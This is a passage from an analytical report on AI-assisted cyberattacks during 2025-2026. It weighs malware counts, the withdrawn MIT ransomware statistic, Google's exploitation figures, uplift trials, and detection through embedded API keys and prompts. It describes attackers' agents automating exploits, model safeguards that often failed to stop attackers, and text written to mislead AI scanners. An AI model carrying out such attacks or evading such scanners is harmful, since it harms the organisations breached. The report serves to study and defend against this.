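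In the strongest statement on this point, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attacker had used language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". That implies that the system worked at least some of the time, but leaves open how often, which matters a great deal for a system that nobody is watching. After vendors patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

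Google also found that agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving bursts of traffic and traces of code that make them easier to detect. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Sabin that this may not matter to criminals who only need to get the data out before anyone reacts. Spies who hope to stay in a network for months have more to lose from being detected. Google expects the tools to become harder to detect as the models improve.

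### What each "first" was first at

Otto describes exploit_agent as the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. Google's sentence, quoted in the article, mentions only finding and exploiting flaws, not choosing victims or what happens after the break-in. Companies have announced several other firsts since 2025, each for something different.

| Who and when | First at what | Main qualification |
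|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | A large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI | People approved the main steps |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | A criminal's zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped to develop | Google may have stopped it before anyone used it |
| Fetterman, September 2026 | Windows malware that takes its orders from language models | No known victims |
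| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026 | Finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it, all without a human in the loop | Success rate unknown |

The May exploit used a flaw that was harder to find than any described for exploit_agent. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool, and the vendor didn't know about the flaw. Google inferred from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score, that AI had helped. exploit_agent's operator automated more of the work, but with flaws that were easier to find, because exploit_agent starts from a patch, which reveals roughly where the flaw is.

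Agents that OpenAI was testing had already broken into Hugging Face in the summer without a person steering them, so exploit_agent wasn't the first to do this to a real organisation either. Attackers' agents running on Cairn had also come close, finding and using weaknesses in individual websites with little direction. Unit 42 confirmed their results at ten organisations, which is better evidence of success than Google has published for exploit_agent. Exploit_agent is new in that it monitors widely used software and tries to turn each patch into an attack. An exploit for a popular web application may work on every site whose owner hasn't updated it, rather than only on one union's website.

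## How much of this has reached real victims, and are attacks rising?

AI-driven attacks have reached real victims. The extortion campaign with Claude Code and the breaches with Cairn alone affected at least 27 organisations. Nobody knows how many other victims there are, and attempts to measure the whole problem give very different impressions. One security company found only 3% of a collection of AI-linked malware on its customers' machines, while a paper from MIT's business school attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Attacks did rise in 2026, especially from late summer onwards. AI probably explains part of the increase, but no published figure shows how much.

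### Unit 42's 405 samples

The 3% figure comes from Unit 42 and is the strongest evidence that AI malware has been overhyped. The researchers gathered 405 files from their company's malware-analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. They accepted any file that used AI in the malware itself, in its delivery or just in its branding, so the collection included cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. They searched records from customers' computers for those exact files and found 12 of them.

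A file counted as having reached a customer if it turned up on a computer running the company's security software, whether or not it did any harm. Unit 42 reports that its products blocked every sample that tried to get into a customer's systems. A separate search of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent in for analysis over a full year found between 15 and 20 of the 405.

Even the 12 include some doubtful cases. Seven were versions of FunkSec that its developer produced within six days in January 2025. Another imitated part of a Chinese security product, and Unit 42 included it because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-themed bait. Unit 42 lists Recipe Lister, a fake recipe program, under AI applications but describes no AI in it. That file turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, but in a count of distinct files it has the same weight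 as a file that reached a single computer.

Many of the other 393 files were research code, like PromptLock, or security teams' tests, and weren't meant for victims. Some pointed at private test addresses, or demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could recover the money. The percentage would be higher without these files, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many there were, or give a comparable figure for ordinary malware. A single company's customers encounter only a small part of what people upload to VirusTotal, so the percentage might be just as low for a random collection of ordinary malware.

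The customer records end in June 2025, so the 12 could not include any newer samples. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 samples were newer.

Skilled attackers can also use AI without leaving a file recognisably linked to it. They can remove a model's chatty comments from the code, or run an agent from their own server, as Cairn's users did. A search for known AI malware on the computers of Cairn's ten known victims might well have found nothing.

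Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs, so existing defences still catch it. This is reasonable for AI-written malware, because a password stealer still has to steal passwords, whoever wrote it. But the 12 files don't test defences against model-querying malware, since none of them is known to query a model. In an interview later in 2026, Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, said that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences, although the first signs of adoption were appearing.

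### Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files

Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched several malware repositories for files with traces of AI. It found 22,331 between February 2025 and February 2026, more than fifty times as many as Unit 42 had collected. The total depends heavily on what counts as a trace.

Some traces are convincing, such as the numbered citation markers that Arctic Wolf found in the middle of malicious code. The Chinese model DeepSeek adds these markers to its answers when it searches the web. Emoji are weak evidence, because people also put them in their own scripts and a careful attacker can delete them. Emoji in Windows batch files, a simple kind of script, produced 30% of the matches, and emoji in other code produced another 9%.

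Signature-based antivirus products did not flag 39% of the files at the time of collection. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign that the files were evading detection or newly built. Some may instead have been harmless, since SentinelOne's similar search for leaked API keys found mostly harmless programs. Arctic Wolf analysed 92 files by hand and chose them partly for their novelty, so we can't infer from that sample how many of the rest were dangerous.

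Several of the files tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library, and crashed before doing anything malicious. Another, called deepseek_rootkit, was a working worm that spread through servers with missing or weak passwords. But bugs prevented it from hiding malware inside the system, which is what a rootkit is supposed to do.

Arctic Wolf argues that the broken files show novices learning, because a novice can keep asking a model for new versions until one works. Its best example of steady improvement is NyxStealer, a commercial password stealer that went through six generations. But NyxStealer's developers seem to have been skilled. A file that crashes shows that somebody tried to make malware, but not that they later succeeded.

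Arctic Wolf connected 1.4% of the files, a little over 300, to known attackers or targeted attacks. It describes most of the others as the work of unknown or less skilled people, but unknown authors are not necessarily unskilled. The search would also have missed skilled attackers who clean up their code.

About 8% of the files, or nearly 1,800, contained code for calling a language model while running. That is far more than the six families with detailed public analyses, though many of the files may be versions of the same programs. Arctic Wolf found that much of the language model use was still primitive, such as inventing names or writing messages, and it doesn't report how many of the files reached a victim.

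According to Arctic Wolf, malware developers adopted DeepSeek's R1 model within weeks of its release on 20 January 2025, causing a surge in new samples. Arctic Wolf's monthly counts begin in February, so they provide no baseline from before the release. They rise from 155 files in February to 1,441 in March and then level off, averaging about 1,870 a month from March to August and 1,760 over the following six months. The company warns that these counts are incomplete, but they show no sustained growth during a year in which language models improved greatly.

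### The withdrawn MIT paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" attackers. Two researchers at MIT Sloan's cybersecurity programme and two employees of the company Safe Security published the working paper on 10 April 2025.

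The division is correct, but the paper counted every attack by any group it had classed as a user of AI, whether or not AI was used in that attack. The 2,272 attacks are exactly the combined total for eight criminal groups, from LockBit with 815 to FunkSec with 74. If a member of LockBit had used a chatbot to correct the grammar of one email, all 815 of the group's attacks would have counted as AI-enabled. The paper's summary went further and stated that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks.

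The evidence for the classifications was also poor. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cited an article predicting that the group would use AI in 2025, which was after the period they studied. The case for including FunkSec is stronger, but its 74 attacks make up only 2.6% of the total. The paper also names WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered malware, though both relied on fixed code written years before chatbots could program.

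The claim spread for months. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) stated that AI powered 80% of ransomware attacks. On 11 September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) repeated the statistic and said it was not theoretical.

Security researchers then harshly criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He said he monitored many of the groups, that the paper gave no evidence they used AI, and that the claim was untrue. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, said he laughed at the title and laughed harder at the methods. MIT Sloan took the paper down and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, promised a revised version. The school also removed references to the paper from an article on its website, Church's *AI cyberattacks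 and three pillars for defense*.

Michael Siegel replied that the main points were that ransomware groups were using more AI, that somebody should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. Those points are sensible, but they are much weaker than the claim in the title. If nobody had yet found a way to measure the use of AI, the paper had no basis for a figure with two decimal places.

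### Who gains from alarm or reassurance?

Security companies benefit when organisations are frightened into spending more on security, and also when they are reassured that the company's own products work. Unit 42 and Arctic Wolf give very different impressions of how much AI malware there is, but both conclude that layered defences work and both describe how well their own products performed. Their data may still be accurate, but their counts of files deserve more trust than their claims about detection, because outsiders can look up a published sample but can't inspect a company's customer records.

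Safe Security stood to gain from the MIT paper, which urged executives to adopt AI-powered management of cyber risk. MIT also stood to gain, because its cybersecurity programme recruits outside members and striking research attracts them. MIT's name probably gave the 80% figure more credibility than it would have had in a company's marketing.

AI companies have more mixed incentives. When Anthropic reports that spies used Claude for most of the work in an intrusion, it advertises that its model is capable and that it catches abuse. But it also admits that its safeguards failed to prevent the attack, which may discourage customers and invite regulation. Companies may therefore prefer to publicise attacks they stopped. When Google announced the first zero-day exploit it believed attackers had developed with AI, it added that its discovery might have prevented a wide-scale attack. Developers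 of open-weight models have less to report, because they can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

Google publishes some of the most useful figures on attacks, but it also sells AI models and security services, which gives it a commercial motive to exaggerate. That motive is less worrying when a company counts the same thing in the same way every year, because any exaggeration should affect the earlier years too.

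### Google's counts of exploited flaws

Google's figures from 2026 are better evidence of a rise in attacks than any collection of malware samples, because they count flaws that attackers have used. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, gives the counts of new and exploited flaws. The monthly zero-day figures come from Otto.

| What Google counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
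| Newly disclosed flaws | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 from January to August 2026 |
| Exploited zero-days | 8 a month in 2025 | 11 a month earlier in 2026, then 22 in August |

Attackers exploited about 18 newly disclosed flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up two thirds from about 11 a month in 2025. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because attackers may use one flaw against a single embassy and another against ten thousand companies.

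The zero-day count also rose sharply. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and saw signs that the number was stabilizing. If attackers exploited 11 a month from January through July 2026 and 22 in August, the total for the year had reached about 99 by the end of August.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain August's count. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. But they aren't independent in practice, because attackers often need several flaws to get into one system, and a single investigation can expose all of them. August is also only one month, and defenders who use AI to investigate break-ins may now catch zero-days they would once have missed.

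In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. Greig reports that the group attributed the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly turning selected flaws into weapons, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The zero-day figures published in November seem to conflict with this. At the 2025 rate, eight months would have brought about 60 zero-days and 85 exploited flaws in total. The actual figures were about 99 and 141, so zero-days would account for roughly 39 of the 56 extra flaws. Unless Google defined the two counts differently or discovered more of August's zero-days after September, new zero-days explain most of the increase.

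Google's researchers said it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to analyse patches with a language model than to look for new zero-days. In November Google described exploit_agent, which shows that at least one attacker was using a model this way, but not how many of the 141 flaws were exploited with a model's help.

AI can also increase attacks when the attackers don't use it. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and the flaw became public in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. If AI helps researchers find more flaws, attackers have more published flaws to choose from, and organisations have more updates to install before attackers exploit the flaws. So even if AI caused the entire rise in attacks, much of it might come from defenders' research.

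The number of disclosures was growing long before attackers had agents. Greig cites figures from the US agency CISA showing that submissions to the national database of flaws rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Many of the disclosures in 2026 came from a few companies, including Oracle and the router firm Totolink, so changes in how those companies look for and report flaws could explain part of the increase. CISA counted more than 67,000 flaws published by late September, and attackers exploited well under 1% of them.

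### Reports of attacks since September

Governments began to report a rise in attacks in autumn 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reports that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

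The British agency gave a direct reason to blame AI, but no number. AI-assisted attacks could also rise without attacks rising overall, if criminals who used to work by hand have switched to agents. Investigators may have become better at recognising agents after a summer of publicity about them. But the mention of persistence suggests more than a change of tools, since an agent can keep trying long after a person would have moved on to another target.

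Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. The daily rate was about eight times as high, and Japanese experts think that many of the breaches involved AI. An increase that large is unlikely to come only from better record-keeping. But one attack can lead to many reports. If intruders break into a company that stores data for hundreds of others, each of those customers may file its own report. Attackers using ARTEX reached more than 2,250 customer accounts through a single backup service, so a few break-ins of that kind could produce most of Japan's increase. Reports can also be filed weeks after the break-in.

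On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*). The warning shows that investigators have seen enough cases to be worried, but it includes no rate to compare with the previous year. October may also be when the FBI first noticed the campaigns rather than when they began.

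The timing is the best evidence that AI caused a good part of the rise. ARTEX appeared in the summer of 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. Cairn's users broke into their known targets in August and September, and agencies in three countries then reported trouble starting in September or October. The three reports are not entirely independent, because allied agencies share intelligence and the same groups may be attacking all three countries. Attackers also had twice as many newly disclosed flaws to choose from in August as in January, and they could have exploited many of them with ordinary scripts.

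## Do language models make attackers more capable, or only faster?

Language models make attackers faster. In controlled trials, they have also helped people get further into a network than most could alone in the same time. It is much less certain that they let skilled attackers do anything new. The rise in attacks during 2026 can't settle this, because attackers could cause the same rise by using old techniques more often.

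### Four kinds of uplift

Uplift is what an attacker can achieve with AI beyond what the same attacker could achieve without it. Nobody can observe how a real criminal who used AI would have done without it, so researchers run trials instead. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe human uplift studies as measuring how AI changes people's performance relative to a status quo. Typically, researchers give AI to a randomly chosen group and withhold it from the rest. The choice of status quo matters, because people may do only slightly better with a new model than with last year's, even if they do much better with either than with a search engine.

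AI can make an attack cheaper or faster, let attackers go after more targets at once, or let them do something they otherwise couldn't. Only the last sounds like a new capability, but the others can increase total harm without any new technique.

Suppose a criminal attacks 100 companies a year, gets into five and does $200,000 of damage to each, or $1 million in all. With an agent, the same criminal attacks 500 companies. The agent is less skilled, so the success rate drops from 5% to 3%, but the criminal still gets into 15 companies and does $3 million of damage. Lower costs also make more victims worth attacking. An attack with a 2% chance of earning $100,000 brings in $2,000 on average, so it is profitable if it costs $50 but not if it costs $5,000.

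Speed matters most for one-days, which are flaws that have been made public but that some organizations haven't patched yet. An attacker who needs ten days to turn a published flaw into a working attack is too late to use it on a company that installs the fix after a week. One who needs two days has five days to get in. In this case the faster attacker is also more capable, because they can break into a company that the slower one can't.

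*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines these effects by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In seven of the nine kinds of attack it covers, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine, and AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers.

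The estimates are rough. Nine human experts estimated AI's effects for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and a language model playing the part of experts estimated them for the others. In the scenario that both assessed, the humans sometimes predicted an increase more than ten times as large as the model did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The calculation still shows that a language model can raise the total by changing any of the four factors.

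Whether an attack is "out of reach" also depends on the attacker. Breaking into an unpatched server is routine for a professional and impossible for most beginners. A model that helps a beginner do it increases the number of people who can carry out the attack, but doesn't create a new kind of attack. Much of the disagreement about uplift comes from people answering different versions of the question.

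### What attackers' prompt logs show

Cisco Talos examined careless attackers' prompt logs and concluded in August 2026 that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they accomplished with AI. Axios' summary of the findings, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), reports that experienced hackers benefited from uses such as automated searches for zero-days, while novices struggled to get beyond building their tools. Talos also found that the models' safeguards often failed to stop attackers.

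One French-speaking attacker was better at running an intrusion than at writing the software for it, and Talos rated their programming as novice to intermediate. The attacker used AI to turn public research on a serious web application flaw into a system that looked for vulnerable sites and collected passwords and keys from them. The attacker got data from 54 of the 9,180 hosts on the target list, or about one in 170. Others had already published the underlying attack, so AI mainly added scale, but it also produced a good deal of code that the attacker would probably have struggled to write alone.

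Another operator knew the bulk email business well but was not much of a programmer. AI built and ran a platform for testing tens of millions of addresses, often after instructions as short as "u do it". The platform's digital signatures, which let email providers check a sender, failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the messages. AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems caused by its own earlier changes. Even so, Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded what this person could do.

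For some people, AI produced a lot of activity but few results. A Brazilian tester of junior to intermediate skill had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none of them worked. An apparent novice kept asking for critical flaws of every kind at once without suggesting where to look, and grew frustrated with the results. The model took more than 4,200 actions in a Chinese-speaking operator's sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from live camera services without an account, but failed to take over a server when asked.

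These cases fit Talos's conclusion that skill matters, but they don't show that skilled attackers get the most uplift, because skilled attackers also do better without AI. Suppose an expert breaks into 20 systems alone and 30 with a model, while a novice goes from none to five. The expert's log would show far more break-ins, but the novice would have gained an ability they lacked. Talos could see only what each attacker did with AI. It also judged skill largely from the files that recorded the results, so good work by a model may have made its user look more skilled.

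In one case, even the model's contribution is uncertain. A Turkish-speaking attacker used AI throughout their server environment and ran a cryptomining operation that peaked at 582 connected miners. The attacker got into many of the machines because their owners had not changed the default password, and Talos found no conversation linking AI to the mining tools. An attacker's regular use of AI therefore doesn't show that AI contributed much to a particular crime.

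### Anthropic's map of banned accounts

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts for Anthropic. Attackers used Claude to develop malware in 560 of them (67%), but used it for lateral movement in only 54 (6.5%). Most attackers used the model to prepare, and few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. Models may have been less useful there, or most of these attackers may never have reached that stage.

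The mix of activity shifted slightly from the first half of the year to the second. Work on developing tools fell by 12%, while looking up the accounts on a system, which attackers usually do after breaking in, rose by 8.9%.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's apparent intent and skill, what the model could contribute, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

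The most useful finding is that the usual signs of a dangerous attacker, technical skill and the number of different techniques used, have become less reliable. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was no better a guide to risk. The median account in the sample used Claude for 16 techniques, which might have suggested a well-funded group five years ago. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low risk used more. The espionage group stood out for its harness, which let Claude Code carry out one stage after another.

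This seems to contradict Talos, which found that skill mattered a great deal. But Talos looked at what attackers managed to build and steal, whereas Anthropic's score also counts what might have happened. A beginner who asks for help inside a company's network can score highly even if the attempt fails. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score, and it describes what someone asked the model to do, regardless of how well it went.

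Anthropic could count only the attackers it caught. If skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, the accounts it missed are the most likely to have shown a connection between skill and danger. The risk score also doesn't estimate what each person could have done without Claude, so a rise in the score doesn't measure uplift. A capable criminal who moves existing work to Claude would raise the average without gaining new abilities.

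### The zero-day that AI probably helped to develop

The zero-day exploit that Google announced in May 2026 is the best candidate for something attackers couldn't have done without AI, because finding a flaw that nobody else knows about usually takes expertise. Several prominent criminals had teamed up to use it against many organisations at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that they used an AI model to help find the flaw and to turn it into an attack, but it doesn't believe the model was Gemini.

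The confidence rests mainly on the exploit's code. Besides the invented severity score, the script had long explanatory comments, detailed help menus and neat, textbook-style formatting. Criminals rarely document their own exploits this thoroughly, so this is good evidence that a model wrote the script. It is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the same script.

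Google's second argument is that language models are well suited to finding this kind of flaw. The developer had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the login check. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. A language model can infer what the developer intended and detect code that conflicts with it. This makes it more likely that AI helped find the flaw, but careful human reviewers find such mistakes in the same way.

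The exploit may never have hurt anyone. Google may have stopped it in time, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' implementation errors probably interfered with its use. If so, the model helped them obtain a valuable exploit that they then failed to use properly.

It is also unclear whether they needed the help. Criminals were finding and buying zero-days long before language models could program, and prominent criminals presumably had the contacts or money to do either. John Hultquist of Google argues in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that for every zero-day traceable to AI, "there are probably many more out there". He may well be right, since deleting a model's comments takes seconds, but for the same reason we can't estimate from the traceable cases how many others exist.

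The same Google report has a clearer example of scale. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google judged that the group couldn't practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. The gain came from doing thousands of checks, each of which was ordinary work for a skilled attacker.

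### Trials with and without AI

The research organisation RAND ran the largest published trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted three chains of hacking tasks and a randomly chosen half had access to AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants were novices and people with some technical background, not expert hackers.

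AI made little clear difference. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them with the later steps.

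AI may have had an effect even though the result isn't statistically significant. If each group had 40 novices and about half of them finished, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 18 percentage points in either direction about one time in nine. The speed figures leave out everyone who failed, so if AI helped some slower people finish, their times would make the AI group look slower than it should. Half of the people with AI also ran into refusals, which slowed them down.

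The trial's results were out of date within months. In April 2026, members of the same team gave the challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and its supervisors did little more than deal with stalled processes. The earlier participants had worked with chatbots for up to eight hours and mostly failed.

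No second group of novices took part, so this wasn't a new trial. But the first trial used the same tasks, and almost none of its novices could finish the harder ones without AI. Anyone who can install Claude Code can now finish them. That is strong evidence of uplift on these tasks, although it doesn't show whether the uplift comes from the newer models or the harness. Someone using a chatbot has to run the commands and pass on the errors, which an agent does for itself. None of the challenges had defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests will need them.

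Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a trial closer to a real break-in. They recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, matched them in pairs by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical copies of a network resembling a company's. The researchers checked each finding and scored it from one to eight points by severity. They also ran the same agent once without a person.

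| Measure | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | One run only |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. The most important difference was how far people got. All 40 participants gained a foothold in the outer, internet-facing part of the network, but only 3 of the 20 without AI got further, compared with 13 of the 20 with it. If AI made no difference, 13 or more of those 16 people would be in the AI group by chance only about once in 650 trials (ignoring the pairing).

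The agent alone scored well by finding many weaknesses in the outer network, but it never got inside. People with AI did get inside, which most people working without AI also failed to do. One run is too few to establish what the agent can't do, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was not the strongest model available in late 2026. Somebody working without AI got the highest individual score. Participants without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the AI group found, including 11 in the two most serious grades.

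The last row of the table shows that testers with AI went outside the area agreed with the client 505 times, compared with 8 times for the others. This is a fault in a tester, but a criminal has no permitted area, so the same behaviour might even help an attacker, unless the extra activity alerts somebody.

These studies disagree about who gains most. RAND's first trial found some evidence that it was novices. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams weren't randomly assigned, so those that chose AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

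How much of the task the model can do may explain most of these results. When it can do the whole task, as Claude Code could with RAND's challenges, the user's skill hardly matters and novices gain most. Experienced users have the advantage when the model can do only part of the task, because someone has to notice its mistakes and choose a better direction. As models improve, they should be able to complete more tasks on their own, and Talos's finding about skill may become less true.

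No published controlled trial has compared people writing or using malware with and without AI. This is a serious gap, given that two thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's sample used Claude to develop malware. Results from penetration testing are only a rough guide to how much AI helps with malware, because malware has to keep working on machines its author has never seen.

### Real uplift or faster work?

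The argument that AI only speeds up familiar work is strongest for skilled attackers. Nearly all the techniques in the public cases are old, and exploit_agent automates a way of studying patches that experts already used. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described the attacks of autumn 2026 as faster and cheaper but not new in kind. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the best tester needed no AI. The zero-day might have been an exception, but no published evidence shows that the criminals couldn't have found or bought it without a model.

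For everyone else, the case for real uplift is stronger. Most testers with AI got into the internal network, while most of those without it spent eight hours and did not. Novices who could not finish RAND's harder challenges could now hand them to an agent. Without AI, somebody who would need two years of training to break into a company can't do it this year. These people might have learned to do the same work eventually, but many would never have done the training.

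The trials can't fully show whether AI made people more capable or only faster, because all the participants worked to a time limit. A tester who would have reached the internal network in the ninth hour counts as a failure, just like one who would never have reached it. A better trial would give the unaided group far more time, perhaps several weeks, and record how its success grew with the hours worked. If that group caught up, AI would mostly have saved people time. If its success levelled off well below that of the AI group, AI would have given people an ability they lacked.

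For skilled attackers, strong evidence of greater capability would be an AI-assisted attack that strong teams could not reproduce without AI, even with the same information and plenty of time. Nobody has published such a result. Both tests should also include defenders, because they have much longer to notice an intruder who takes three weeks than an agent that does the same work in an afternoon.

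## What limits this malware, and what can be done against it?

Malware that calls a language model has weaknesses that ordinary malware doesn't. It needs either an account with an AI service, which the service can close, or a powerful processor and a very large model file. Defenders can do little with these weaknesses when attackers run an agent on their own servers. Organisations then have to rely on ordinary measures such as patching and separating networks, and faster attacks have made it much harder to patch in time.

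### Accounts, connections and hardware

Malware that uses a commercial AI service usually carries an API key and the instructions it will send to the model. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, a study by SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, notes that cancelling the key may stop the malware from working. Leaked keys aren't always cancelled, however. SentinelLABS found 284 Hugging Face keys in samples of LAMEHUG, and the keys had already appeared in a dump of leaked credentials in 2023. At least one evidently still worked two years later, when APT28 used the malware against Ukraine. The malware would have had nothing to run if Hugging Face or the keys' owners had cancelled them after the leak.

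The malware also has to contact the AI service from the victim's network. SentinelLABS warns that this traffic is hard to distinguish from legitimate use, which is true on a programmer's laptop. But a payroll server or a hospital scanner rarely has reason to contact a language model, so an organisation can block AI services on such machines and investigate any attempt to reach them.

Malware that brings its own model doesn't need an account, but it needs suitable hardware and time to copy the model. At 100 megabits per second, copying the largest model in Palisade's experiment takes more than two and a half hours, which gives a company that monitors its network a fair chance to notice. On the fast connections inside a data centre, copying may take only minutes. These requirements will also shrink if smaller models become good enough.

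Unreliable code is probably the limit that attackers will overcome first, because models will write less of it as they improve. For now, faulty code like the Toronto worm's can leave crashed programs and error messages for defenders to find.

### Hunting for keys and prompts

Because the malware depends on keys and instructions, SentinelLABS could search for it in two ways. Keys from the large AI companies follow recognisable patterns, so the researchers searched VirusTotal for files containing them. They found more than 7,000, about half of them Android apps. To avoid reading them all, they grouped files that shared keys and started with those that contained the most keys, because known malware had carried several. This method worked but was slow.

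They also searched for the prompts themselves. Prompts are often written in plain language, so a program's purpose can be easier to see in them than in its code. The researchers had a language model score each prompt for malicious intent, then looked through the highest-scoring ones. They found many hacking tools this way, including one that adds security flaws to sound code.

The search for keys led to MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a program that gives an attacker remote control, depending on which the person running it chooses. MalTerminal contacts an address that OpenAI began to phase out in early November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack or tried to sell it. The related files included a scanner for detecting malicious code, which makes it more plausible that the author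 was a researcher or a security tester.

Cisco Talos's CAIRN applies the same idea to a wider range of traces. Fetterman describes up to 24 filters, including one for contact with AI services and one for software that runs a model on the victim's machine. Most files with a trace of AI are harmless, so CAIRN sorts the matches into three tiers. Files in the first tier contain some trace of AI, those in the second contain a combination of traces that suggests the program actually uses AI, and those in the third match a known malware family.

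CLOSEDQUORUM was the first result Talos published. Markovic reports that Talos also traced a piece of text, written to mislead AI-based scanners, from a named instructor of security testers to unrelated malware. The text appeared there within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. Malware developers evidently copy such text from one another, so researchers can use a phrase found in one sample to find others.

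### What AI companies can do

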